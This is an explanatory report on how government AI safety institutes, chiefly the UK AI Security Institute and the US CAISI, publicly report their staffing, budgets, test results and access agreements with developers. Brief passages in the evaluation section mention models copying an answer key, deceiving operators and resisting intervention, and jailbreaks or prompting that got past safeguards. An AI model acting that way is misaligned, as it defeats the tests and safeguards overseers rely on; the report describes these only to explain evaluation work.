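# How government AI safety institutes report their work to the public

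## The government bodies that test AI models

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to learn what the models can do and what harm could follow. The UK set up the first in November 2023, and several other governments soon created their own. Most institutes are not regulators. Developers give them access to unreleased models voluntarily, and the institutes largely decide how much to tell the public. Most of the public record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

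### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests and putting filters between it and the user.

One capability test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in autumn 2026. The questions concern "dual-use" work, such as synthesis procedures that could produce either a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 models on it. They were right roughly half the time, and the best scored about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

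A score like that is not enough to show how much a model would help someone make a weapon, so institutes combine several methods. *Our First Year*, a November 2024 post by UK AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, described three. Automated benchmarks use hundreds of questions to assess a model quickly. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, people such as novices or computer science undergraduates use AI on a potentially harmful task, and testers measure whether it helped them.

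Behaviour means what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Testers might give a model a programming task, leave the answer key accessible, and record whether it does the work or copies the answers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, includes deceiving human operators and adapting to human attempts to intervene in this category.

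A safeguards evaluation measures how hard it is to get past a model's protections, and it produces figures such as the percentage of attempts blocked. In June 2026 the US government reviewed a report in which Amazon researchers had got past the protections of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 by prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic trained a new filter and said that it blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

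One test can measure more than one of these properties, so a report has to make clear which one a number describes. DualChem measures knowledge, for example, but Scale's tests with it also showed a weakness in safeguards, because models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. A low score on dangerous chemistry is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or may have it and refuse to answer.

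Pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it, helps with this problem. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre. Evaluators can then measure what the model knows, including on questions it would otherwise refuse to answer. Early testing also gives the developer time to fix the problems testers find, and it alerts officials to a new capability before anyone outside can misuse it.

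An institute can test an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, without an agreement with its developer. However, it then gets the model no earlier than the public does. CAISI, for example, assessed the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026.

### Origins and names

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. In November 2023, around the first global AI Safety Summit, the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In the institute's founding paper, the government gave it three functions: evaluate advanced AI systems, drive basic research on AI safety, and help companies, governments, academia and the public exchange information. The Taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public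 services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, stayed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

On 14 February 2025 the institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute. The founding paper had defined "AI safety" as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, and "AI security" as protecting AI systems themselves from attack. The institute's scope included both, so by those definitions the new name covers only part of its work.

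The American body began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2025) that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials said that the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to establish the centre permanently in law, has said that it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

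The third name appears to follow from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" on their websites and in their reports. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text. The centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 still carries the name CAISI. In documents from 2024, "AISI" can mean either country's institute.

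Both bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which governments established in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the Network's ten members as of July 2026: the UK, France, the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, the only African member. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the Network adopted its present name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when the UK also became its coordinator. Within about a year, both bodies and the Network had dropped the word "safety" from their names. The Network works mainly on shared methods, and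 around its meeting in Seoul in July 2026 it completed its first guidance on good practice, for independent evaluators.

### Legal position

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to submit a model, and neither approves or bans models. The UK founding paper says the institute "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for release decisions. It also rules out declaring any system "safe", because evaluations may miss the limits of a model's capabilities. The UK institute's access to models began with a pledge that leading companies had made to the Taskforce.

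CAISI's formal position is similar. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mandate is to establish voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified settings, where results are much harder to publish.

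An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary channel. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

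CAISI's testing is described as voluntary, but its parent, the Commerce Department, can restrict models, and it did so that same June. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its more powerful sibling Mythos 5, citing the risk that users could get round their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and thought them extremely strong. The department, rather than CAISI, came close to banning and then clearing the model, but CAISI's testers were involved, and developers will presumably remember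 that when they negotiate over access.

In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. Developers can legally turn UK AISI away, but they risk a penalty if they obstruct the AI Office. An institute that depends on consent therefore has to consider whether a harsh report will lead a developer to withhold its next model. A regulator has less need to worry about losing access, though it may have its own reasons to keep quiet while a case is open.

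No statute specifically requires UK AISI or CAISI to publish evaluation results. Ministers created UK AISI and the executive branch created CAISI, so neither has a founding act that could impose this duty. In 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put UK AISI on a statutory footing, but Parliament had not passed an act to do so by autumn 2026. The American bill to write CAISI into law had cleared only a House committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

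Public reporting by the two bodies is a matter of policy, and the UK and US policies differ. The UK founding paper promises to share findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public. The mandate on NIST's page lists guidelines, agreements, evaluations, coordination with other agencies and the defence of US interests abroad. It does not mention publishing results, so only the UK body has a stated promise that readers can hold it to.

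### Who reads the reports

Legislators decide whether the work continues, so they need to know what it costs, how much testing the money buys and whether developers are cooperating. The UK founding paper made funding for the rest of the decade conditional on the institute showing that it still needs the money, which is hard to do without reporting publicly on its work. In the United States, Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News.

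Developers need the most detail and need it first. A company can fix a weakness only if the testers explain how they found it, and some of that explanation would be dangerous to publish. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things its agreements support, and a public report is poorly suited to that purpose.

Other governments have difficulty comparing test results. The same models are in use in their countries, and few of these governments can test everything themselves, so they need to know whether a result from London would hold under the settings and scoring rules that testers use in Tokyo or Ottawa. The Network's guidance discusses this problem at length.

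Researchers want to know enough about a test's method to check the result. The Canadian institute has argued for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methodology, while withholding items such as hazardous datasets and working attacks. Another reason to keep test questions private is that models learn from tests that circulate widely. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the value of DualChem depends on no model having seen its material.

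The public needs a plain statement of what the testers examined, how serious the result is and what it leaves open. Ilott and Leung directly addressed the natural misreading that a tested model must be safe, writing that their tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that sensitive material prevents the institute from releasing all its results. France's institute gives advice that suits any of these readers, which is to decide first what decision the work will inform, and for whom, and to state the limitations in the report. A single document written for all five audiences will probably serve the developer badly and bore the public.

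### What an institute can report on

An institute can report on its activity, its agreements and its findings. Activity covers the tests it ran, its staff, spending and partners, and its plans. A progress report is a dated public account of this activity, as distinct from a report of test results. *Our First Year*, an early example, reports that UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first twelve months. In May 2026, CAISI reported a total of more than 40 evaluations. The two figures are not comparable, because one counts models and the other counts evaluations, and a single model can go through several evaluations. Neither figure includes what the testers found.

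An institute's agreements with developers determine what it can see. The May 2026 announcement listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as developers that had signed agreements with CAISI. Readers who do not know which companies grant access, and to what, cannot tell whether a model is missing from the results because it raised no concern or because nobody tested it.

Findings are the results of an institute's tests. The institute may publish them in a report on one named model, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, or in a pooled report, which gives results across many models without naming each one. Some findings appear instead in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks.

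## Reporting activity, staff and budget

Between September 2023 and May 2024, UK AISI and the Taskforce that preceded it published four numbered progress reports. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired both bodies, wrote them in the first person and compared them to the updates that start-ups send their investors. The reports include more about who was joining and leaving than either of the annual reviews that followed, but none gives the cost of the work.

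### The four progress reports

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first report on 7 September 2023, after 11 weeks of work. According to the report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had only one researcher working on frontier AI (the most advanced models) in June, with three years' experience in the field. The new team had over 50 years of experience between them. The report named the senior hires: Yarin Gal, who became research director while keeping his post at Oxford; David Krueger of Cambridge, who would help plan the research programme; and Ollie Ilott, who came from the Prime Minister's office to be director. The seven members of the advisory board included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

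The September report also announced partnerships with four organisations and explained what each would do. The security firm Trail of Bits, for instance, would study the cyber risks of frontier models, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project would join on secondment to develop tests of social effects. The report contained no test results, which is unsurprising after 11 weeks. Hogarth planned to enlarge the team about tenfold. He did not say how many people were in it or how much they had spent, but he said the spending would eventually appear in DSIT's annual report and accounts. He also promised that appointments would follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy, but he did not list anyone's interests. A list would have been useful because several recruits had come from AI companies.

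The first two reports don't say how many researchers worked in the Frontier AI Taskforce, but DSIT said in a written answer to a parliamentary question that there were 14. The answer probably dates from the same weeks as the reports, because the body had that name only from 7 September until early November 2023.

The second report, Hogarth's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), followed on 30 October. The team's combined experience had risen to 150 years, and Hogarth wrote that its capacity had tripled. He announced two recruits, Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI. He acknowledged that recruitment was hard and that the government could not match what AI companies paid. The report named all of the Taskforce's partner organisations, which now numbered 11. The two newest were Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, and OpenMined,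 which builds infrastructure for sharing access to models.

In the October report, the Taskforce promised ten-minute demonstrations at the AI Safety Summit, covering misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Four months after companies had pledged early access to their models, the Taskforce was still working with them "to secure" it. Hogarth did not say which companies had provided anything. The report again omitted headcount and spending. He listed "hundreds of papers at top conferences" as an achievement, but that figure combined the work of the research team and its partners, so readers can learn little about the team from it.

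The Taskforce had become the institute by the time of the third report, Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), published on 5 February. It was the first report to give a headcount, with 23 technical researchers and a target of 50–60 by the end of the year. Geoffrey Irving of Google DeepMind and Chris Summerfield of Oxford joined as research directors. Hogarth also reported two departures. Krueger was returning to academic work, and the institute and Chowdhury had agreed to look for other ways of working together, about three months after her arrival was announced. The number of partners had grown to over 20, but this time he named only three of the new ones.

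The February report said that pre-deployment testing had begun and would cover misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. It did not say how many models the institute had tested, whose they were or what the testers had found. It also left out the budget and all staff who were not technical researchers. Two weeks later, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024), a written answer on behalf of DSIT, gave a combined figure of roughly 200 officials for the institute and the department's AI Policy Directorate. A reader who saw only that figure could easily think the institute was several times its real size, and the reports gave no staff total to correct this.

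The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) appeared on the institute's new website in May, in the week of the Seoul summit. The technical team had grown to more than 30 people, and Leung had become chief technology officer. The institute would open an office in San Francisco. It had agreed to work with its American and Canadian counterparts, and the Canadian agreement would let the two institutes second staff to each other. It had also made Inspect, its software for running evaluations, available to anyone.

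The May report was the first to come with test results. In April the institute had tested publicly available models on cyber, chemical and biological, autonomy and safeguards tasks, and had found that even basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's rules) defeated the safeguards. Hogarth added that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release, but he did not name it. He did not give a count of partner organisations, mention any departures or repeat the year-end staffing target, which was seven months away.

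### How the staffing measure changed

In September 2023 Hogarth tentatively suggested combined years of experience as a measure, writing "If this is our metric for state capacity". In October he wrote that the Taskforce had promised to hold itself "accountable" by tracking the total. By February the total was the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator) and had risen from 150 to 168 years. The May report omitted it without explanation.

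Combined years of experience was a poor measure of team size to begin with. One professor with 15 years in the field adds as much to the total as five researchers with three years each. If DSIT's 14 researchers were the team that had just over 50 years in September, they averaged about 3.6 years each, and if they were the October team, they averaged nearly 11. A few senior hires can easily raise the total, so a team that needs many people to run tests could report a high figure and still be short-staffed.

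A bigger problem for comparison is that only the February report gives both measures. It lists 168 years of experience and 23 researchers, or about 7.3 years each if the same people are in both figures. Before February the institute published only years of experience, apart from the undated headcount of 14, and afterwards it published only headcount. Total experience tripled in the autumn and grew by only 12 percent over the winter, but a reader cannot tell whether hiring slowed or the institute had started taking on younger people. The winter figure presumably also reflects the two departures, but the report does not give their years of experience.

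The institute's headcount grew from 23 to 30 in the roughly three and a half months between its February and May reports, or about 2 people a month. To reach its target of 50–60 by the end of December, it had to add 20 to 30 more in about seven and a third months, or roughly 2.7 to 4.1 a month. It therefore had to hire roughly between a third faster and twice as fast as it had in the spring.

However, the May report says "over 30", and the result of the calculation depends on how far over 30 the true figure was. If it was 36, the institute had been adding 3.7 people a month and needed only 1.9 to 3.3 a month to reach the target, so it was already ahead of schedule. Both readings fit the published text. An exact number, which the institute must have had, would have shown which was correct.

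The institute did not state in its later reviews whether it met the target. It had over 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026, so it passed 60 at some point before then. Steady growth from 30 in May 2024 to 100 in March 2026 would have put it at about 53 at the end of 2024, inside the target range. This estimate is rough because both figures are minimums, and "technical staff" may include people whom the institute would not have counted as "technical researchers" in its 2024 reports. The institute probably came close to the target, but the public record is not enough to confirm it.

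DSIT could give exact staffing figures when it chose to. In September 2024, a minister told an MP that i.AI, a DSIT unit that builds AI tools for government, had a headcount of 43 against an agreed 70 (Clark, 2024, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*). UK AISI's progress towards its own target needed to be reported in the same format. But the following summer, the same minister described UK AISI to Parliament as "one of the world's largest teams dedicated to AI security" (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

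### After the fourth report

The institute replaced the numbered series with separate blog posts and, in November 2024, a first-year review. The AI Security Institute website lists five posts about the organisation between mid-September and early November 2024: a conference announcement, an essay by Irving on why he joined, a call for grant applications, lessons from early evaluations and a bounty for new tests. The posts are dated but have no common format, and a reader has to piece them together to work out what the institute did that autumn.

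Ilott and Leung reported in their review that 16 models had been evaluated in the first year, a figure that none of the progress reports had contained. They also described the methods and purposes of the tests more fully than Hogarth had. They wrote much less about the organisation itself, giving no budget and no headcount, although the deadline for reaching 50–60 staff was less than two months away.

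The next annual review, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), came thirteen months later. It listed ten achievements, beginning with the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, which pools results from two years of testing. Beaumont gave figures for several others, including a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants and an exercise with the company Grey Swan in which people attacked AI agents and identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. He wrote that the team had grown but didn't say by how much. He had become director only a few months earlier and did not mention whom he had replaced. A review in the earlier format would probably have included the previous director's departure.

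The testing figures have also become harder to follow. Beaumont's section on testing is headed "We tested more frontier AI systems than ever before" and gives a total of more than 30 models since the institute began. Subtracting the 16 from the first year leaves at least 15 for the following thirteen months. The heading may well be true, but these figures don't confirm it, because 15 would be fewer than in the first year. In July 2026 DSIT's accounts again gave the total as "more than 30", although the institute surely tested models in the first months of 2026.

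The institute now publishes some documents in response to events rather than on a schedule. On 30 November 2026 it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and it briefed him on growing risks from AI. The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

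Readers gained a lot from the change, because the progress reports contained almost no findings, while the later posts and papers contain many, along with tools that outsiders can use. For most people, a study with 76,000 participants is more valuable than news of another partner organisation. But readers lost the continuity of a report every two to four months that repeated at least some of its measures, named people who had left and set a target that anyone could check. This loss matters most to legislators and others who have to judge whether the institute is growing as planned and spending its money well. The institute could have preserved that continuity by publishing a one-page table alongside its research.

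### The latest UK figures

The most recent official headcount is in the annual report and accounts of DSIT (2026), which cover the year to 31 March 2026 and were laid before Parliament on 14 July. In his introductory statement, the department's permanent secretary wrote that the institute had grown to "over a 100 technical staff". In May, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, in *The New York Times*, had put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees. The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so its full staff must be larger than its technical staff. The newspaper was probably rounding or counting only technical staff, but an official total for all staff would remove the doubt.

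On its "About" page, the AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million per financial year. It also lists more than £15 million in grants and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, but does not specify whether the grants come out of the £66 million. The budget equals £660,000 for each of 100 technical staff, but some of it pays for other staff and presumably for computing. The institute does not provide a breakdown on the page.

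Two larger sums are also cited, but neither is an annual budget, so the £66 million is the right figure for comparing institutes. One is the Taskforce's initial £100 million. Ministers told the UK Parliament in September 2023 that its purpose was to help the country adopt safe AI, which is broader than testing models. The other is the £360 million of government backing that *The New York Times* reported, which would last about five and a half years at £66 million a year.

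No single document gives the institute's current leadership. In June 2026 the "About" page listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Leung as chief technology officer and Hogarth as chair. Henry de Zoete was director by 7 September, when the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to him under that title to complain that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The November letter to the Prime Minister names two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which does not name a successor.

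Next year's figures may be harder to find, because the department that published the earlier ones no longer exists. According to the government's page for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), it existed until 2026 and its responsibilities went to two other departments and the Cabinet Office. In July, Computer Weekly reported, a minister said that UK AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, although at the end of November the institute's website still placed it in DSIT. The first progress report promised that the institute's spending would appear in DSIT's accounts, so it will now need to be published elsewhere. The Cabinet Office's accounts are the most likely place, but the institute is a small part of a large organisation and its spending might not be listed separately.

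### What other institutes publish

The commonly cited figure for the US institute's budget comes from the press. An Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026 says that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) repeats both figures, and *The New York Times* had reported about $10 million in May. The ratio is roughly right. At the exchange rate implied by the newspaper's conversion of £360 million to $480 million, the UK institute's £66 million is about $88 million, so the American budget is between one-eighth and one-ninth of the British one. The comparison assumes that the two budgets pay for the same things, but nobody has published a breakdown to confirm this.

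Press coverage of the other institutes concentrates on their creation and their agreements. For example, ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that Australia's new institute is to monitor and test AI capabilities, share information about their risks, and exchange staff with the UK institute. It does not give the Australian institute's staff numbers or cost. In the table, "not established" means that this coverage gives no figure. Several of these institutes may well publish one on their own websites or in a ministry's budget, so the entry does not imply secrecy.

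| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Activity, partners and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff (DSIT) | £66 million (AI Security Institute) | More than 30 models tested; annual reviews in 2024 and 2025 |
| CAISI (US) | Not established; no permanent director in November 2026 (ABC News) | $10 million (ABC News) | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026; named agreements with developers |
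| EU AI Office | Not established | Not established | Regulates developers under the AI Act; member of the Network |
| Japan | Not established | Not established | Member of the Network |
| South Korea | Not established | Not established | Member of the Network, which met in Seoul in July 2026 |
| Singapore | Not established | Not established | Member of the Network |
| Canada | Not established | Not established | Agreement with the UK in 2024, including staff secondments |
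| Australia | Not established | Not established | Agreement with the UK, including staff exchanges (ITPro) |

Ranking the EU AI Office against the others by staff or budget would be unwise, because it enforces a law as well as testing models, and a total for the whole office would include people who do neither research nor evaluation. Any figure for the office would have to count the people who work on general-purpose models separately.

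### A minimum set of figures

Very little would be needed to make an institute's successive reports comparable. Most of it is information that a manager would have to hand anyway, and none of it requires publishing a dangerous test result. An institute could fit the following on one page, every six or twelve months:

- The period covered and the date of each count. Without these, a rate such as 2 hires a month is partly guesswork.
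- Staff in post, as an exact full-time equivalent, with technical staff separate from everyone else. Secondees and people who keep a university post, as Gal did, should have their own line.
- The number of people who joined and left during the period. The opening headcount plus joiners minus leavers should equal the closing headcount, which gives readers a simple check. It would also have shown whether the slow growth in experience over the winter of 2023–24 came from weak hiring or from departures.
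- Any staffing target, with its deadline, repeated in every report until the deadline passes and then followed by the result.
- Budget and actual spending for the period, divided at least into staff, computing, grants and other costs.
- The number of different models tested in the period and since the institute began, and separately the number of evaluations. The institute should also say how many of the models it tested before release. If that number is one or two, readers may be able to guess which models it refers to, so this line is safer in an annual report than in a quarterly one.
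- The number of partner organisations with a current agreement, and the number whose agreements have ended. A total that only ever rises, as the UK's did from 4 to 11 to over 20, may include partnerships that are no longer active.
- The holders of the senior posts on the closing date, including any post that is vacant or filled temporarily.
- The previous report's value beside each new one. When an institute changes a definition or drops a measure, it should publish the old and new versions together at least once, as the February 2024 report did with years of experience and headcount, and explain the change.

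## Reporting agreements with developers and access to models

The models an institute can test depend on what each developer has agreed to provide and on what terms, so readers cannot identify them from a count of partners. Institutes publish very little about what developers provide or the terms. This lack of information became important in autumn 2026, when UK AISI did not have access to at least one leading American model, and outsiders had to infer what it could still access from letters, speeches and anonymous briefings.

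### The instruments in use

The most formal type of agreement on the public record is the memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of what two parties intend to do, usually without legal force. The UK government has published the full text of one with Google DeepMind, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Testing is a small part of it. The company also agrees, for example, to try to develop a version of its Gemini model for England's national curriculum, and to give British scientists priority access to its research tools. It offers UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, but the memorandum does not define that phrase.

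The government has also published a memorandum with Anthropic. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, official advice to the former prime minister about a post with the company, cites the memorandum in a footnote as a page on the government's website.

Readers depend on announcements for information about the American agreements. In August 2024 the US institute signed separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* summarises in a few paragraphs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. NIST announced the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in the same way, but did not call them memoranda or say whether they are binding.

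Much of UK AISI's testing rests on looser arrangements. Its director, Henry de Zoete, has described them as "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers". Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind has worked with the institute on testing since November 2023, which was two years before the published memorandum. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written answer of October 2025 that the institute tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. Readers can learn from such descriptions that an arrangement exists, but almost nothing about its terms.

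The published memorandum may not be the document that governs testing, because it is "without prejudice to any existing or future binding agreements" and a confidential contract could exist alongside it. UK AISI and Google DeepMind announced a second memorandum for joint research on the same day. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data, shared ideas and joint publications, and Isaac and Larter add access to the company's proprietary models.

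The research memorandum prompted Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, to ask whether the institute could stay objective about a partner's models. Isaac, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, did not answer directly. He said the research was a separate relationship, no money would change hands, and the researchers would publish their results for anyone to review. His promise covers work on questions such as how chatbots affect mental health, but not the institute's tests of unreleased Gemini models, which most readers would want to see.

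### The terms a reader needs

To interpret an institute's results, or the lack of them, a reader needs to know the following about each agreement:

- The parties, including any other agency or government that may use the model or see the results.
- The start and end dates.
- The models covered. "Frontier models" could mean every release or only those that the developer considers a big advance.
- The depth of access. Testers may get the same interface as a customer, or they may also get documentation, internal tools and details of the safeguards. The number of days they have before release belongs here too.
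- Whether they get a version with safeguards removed, which affects how to read a low score.
- Who may publish results, and when.
- Whether the developer reviews the text first, and whether it can block publication or only correct errors and protect secrets.
- How either side can leave, and what happens to unpublished results if one does.

The table applies these terms to five sets of arrangements. "Not stated" means the published text or announcement leaves the term out, though the parties may well have settled it in private.

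| Term | US with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | The same, renegotiated | US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | UK with Google DeepMind, 2025 | UK with Microsoft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | US AI Safety Institute and each company | CAISI; companies not named by NIST | CAISI and each company | DSIT and Google LLC | UK AISI and Microsoft |
| Dates | Announced 29 August 2024; end not stated | Not stated | Announced 5 May 2026; end not stated | Published 11 December 2025; runs for 36 months | Announced 5 May 2026; end not stated |
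| Models covered | "Major new models" | Not stated | Not stated | "Frontier models", none named | Not stated |
| Depth of access | Before and after release; otherwise not stated | Before and after release; otherwise not stated | Before and after release; classified testing possible | "Priority technical access" | Not stated |
| Safeguards removed | Not stated | "Frequently", across CAISI's agreements | "Frequently", across CAISI's agreements | Not stated | Not stated |
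| Who may publish | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for tests; joint publication of research | Not stated |
| Developer reviews text | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| How either side leaves | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, apart from expiry | Not stated |

The bottom three rows are almost empty, although they cover the terms that determine what the public eventually learns. Unless readers know whether a developer can delay or veto a report, they can't tell whether an institute's silence about a model is its own decision or may be due to the developer's objection. Publishing one sentence on each term would resolve this, and it is hard to see what commercial secret that could reveal.

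A reader of a particular CAISI result can't tell from the word "frequently" whether the testers had a version of that model with reduced safeguards.

NIST wrote in May 2026 that earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not say which terms had changed or name the companies, though MeriTalk identified them as Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed agreements in 2024. The renegotiation presumably came after June 2025, when Lutnick gave the centre its new role.

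One of the changes may have concerned British involvement. In 2024 NIST said that the US institute would give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on their models "in close collaboration" with its UK partners. Its 2026 announcement said that evaluators from across the US government might take part and that they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts. It did not mention the UK. This is weak evidence that any collaboration had ended, because the notice was short and the two institutes published a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3 that summer. Within four months of the announcement, however, it mattered a great deal whether American agreements gave British testers access to models.

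Microsoft announced its American and British agreements together. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists three subjects for joint work: methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and how conversational AI affects users in sensitive contexts. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the American work as developing shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. A company could do all of this without handing over an unreleased model, so the British partnership is not evidence of pre-deployment access.

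After finishing their work, institutes sometimes disclose how much access they had. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, by autumn 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had given government testers models, documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards. This description is more specific than any entry in the table. An institute that can't publish a contract can still report the access it used.

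### The access dispute of autumn 2026

The New York Times reported that when Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it, and that the institute released findings six days later. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

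That person was describing past access. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered access by any foreign national. That wording was broad enough to include British government testers.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and said it was available only to a set of US organisations. Kelly, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and others reported that UK AISI had not received it. According to ITPro, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times cited UK officials who saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. An opposition leader raised the newspaper's report in Parliament. The prime minister's answer,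 quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, covered the risks and benefits of AI for national security but did not address access.

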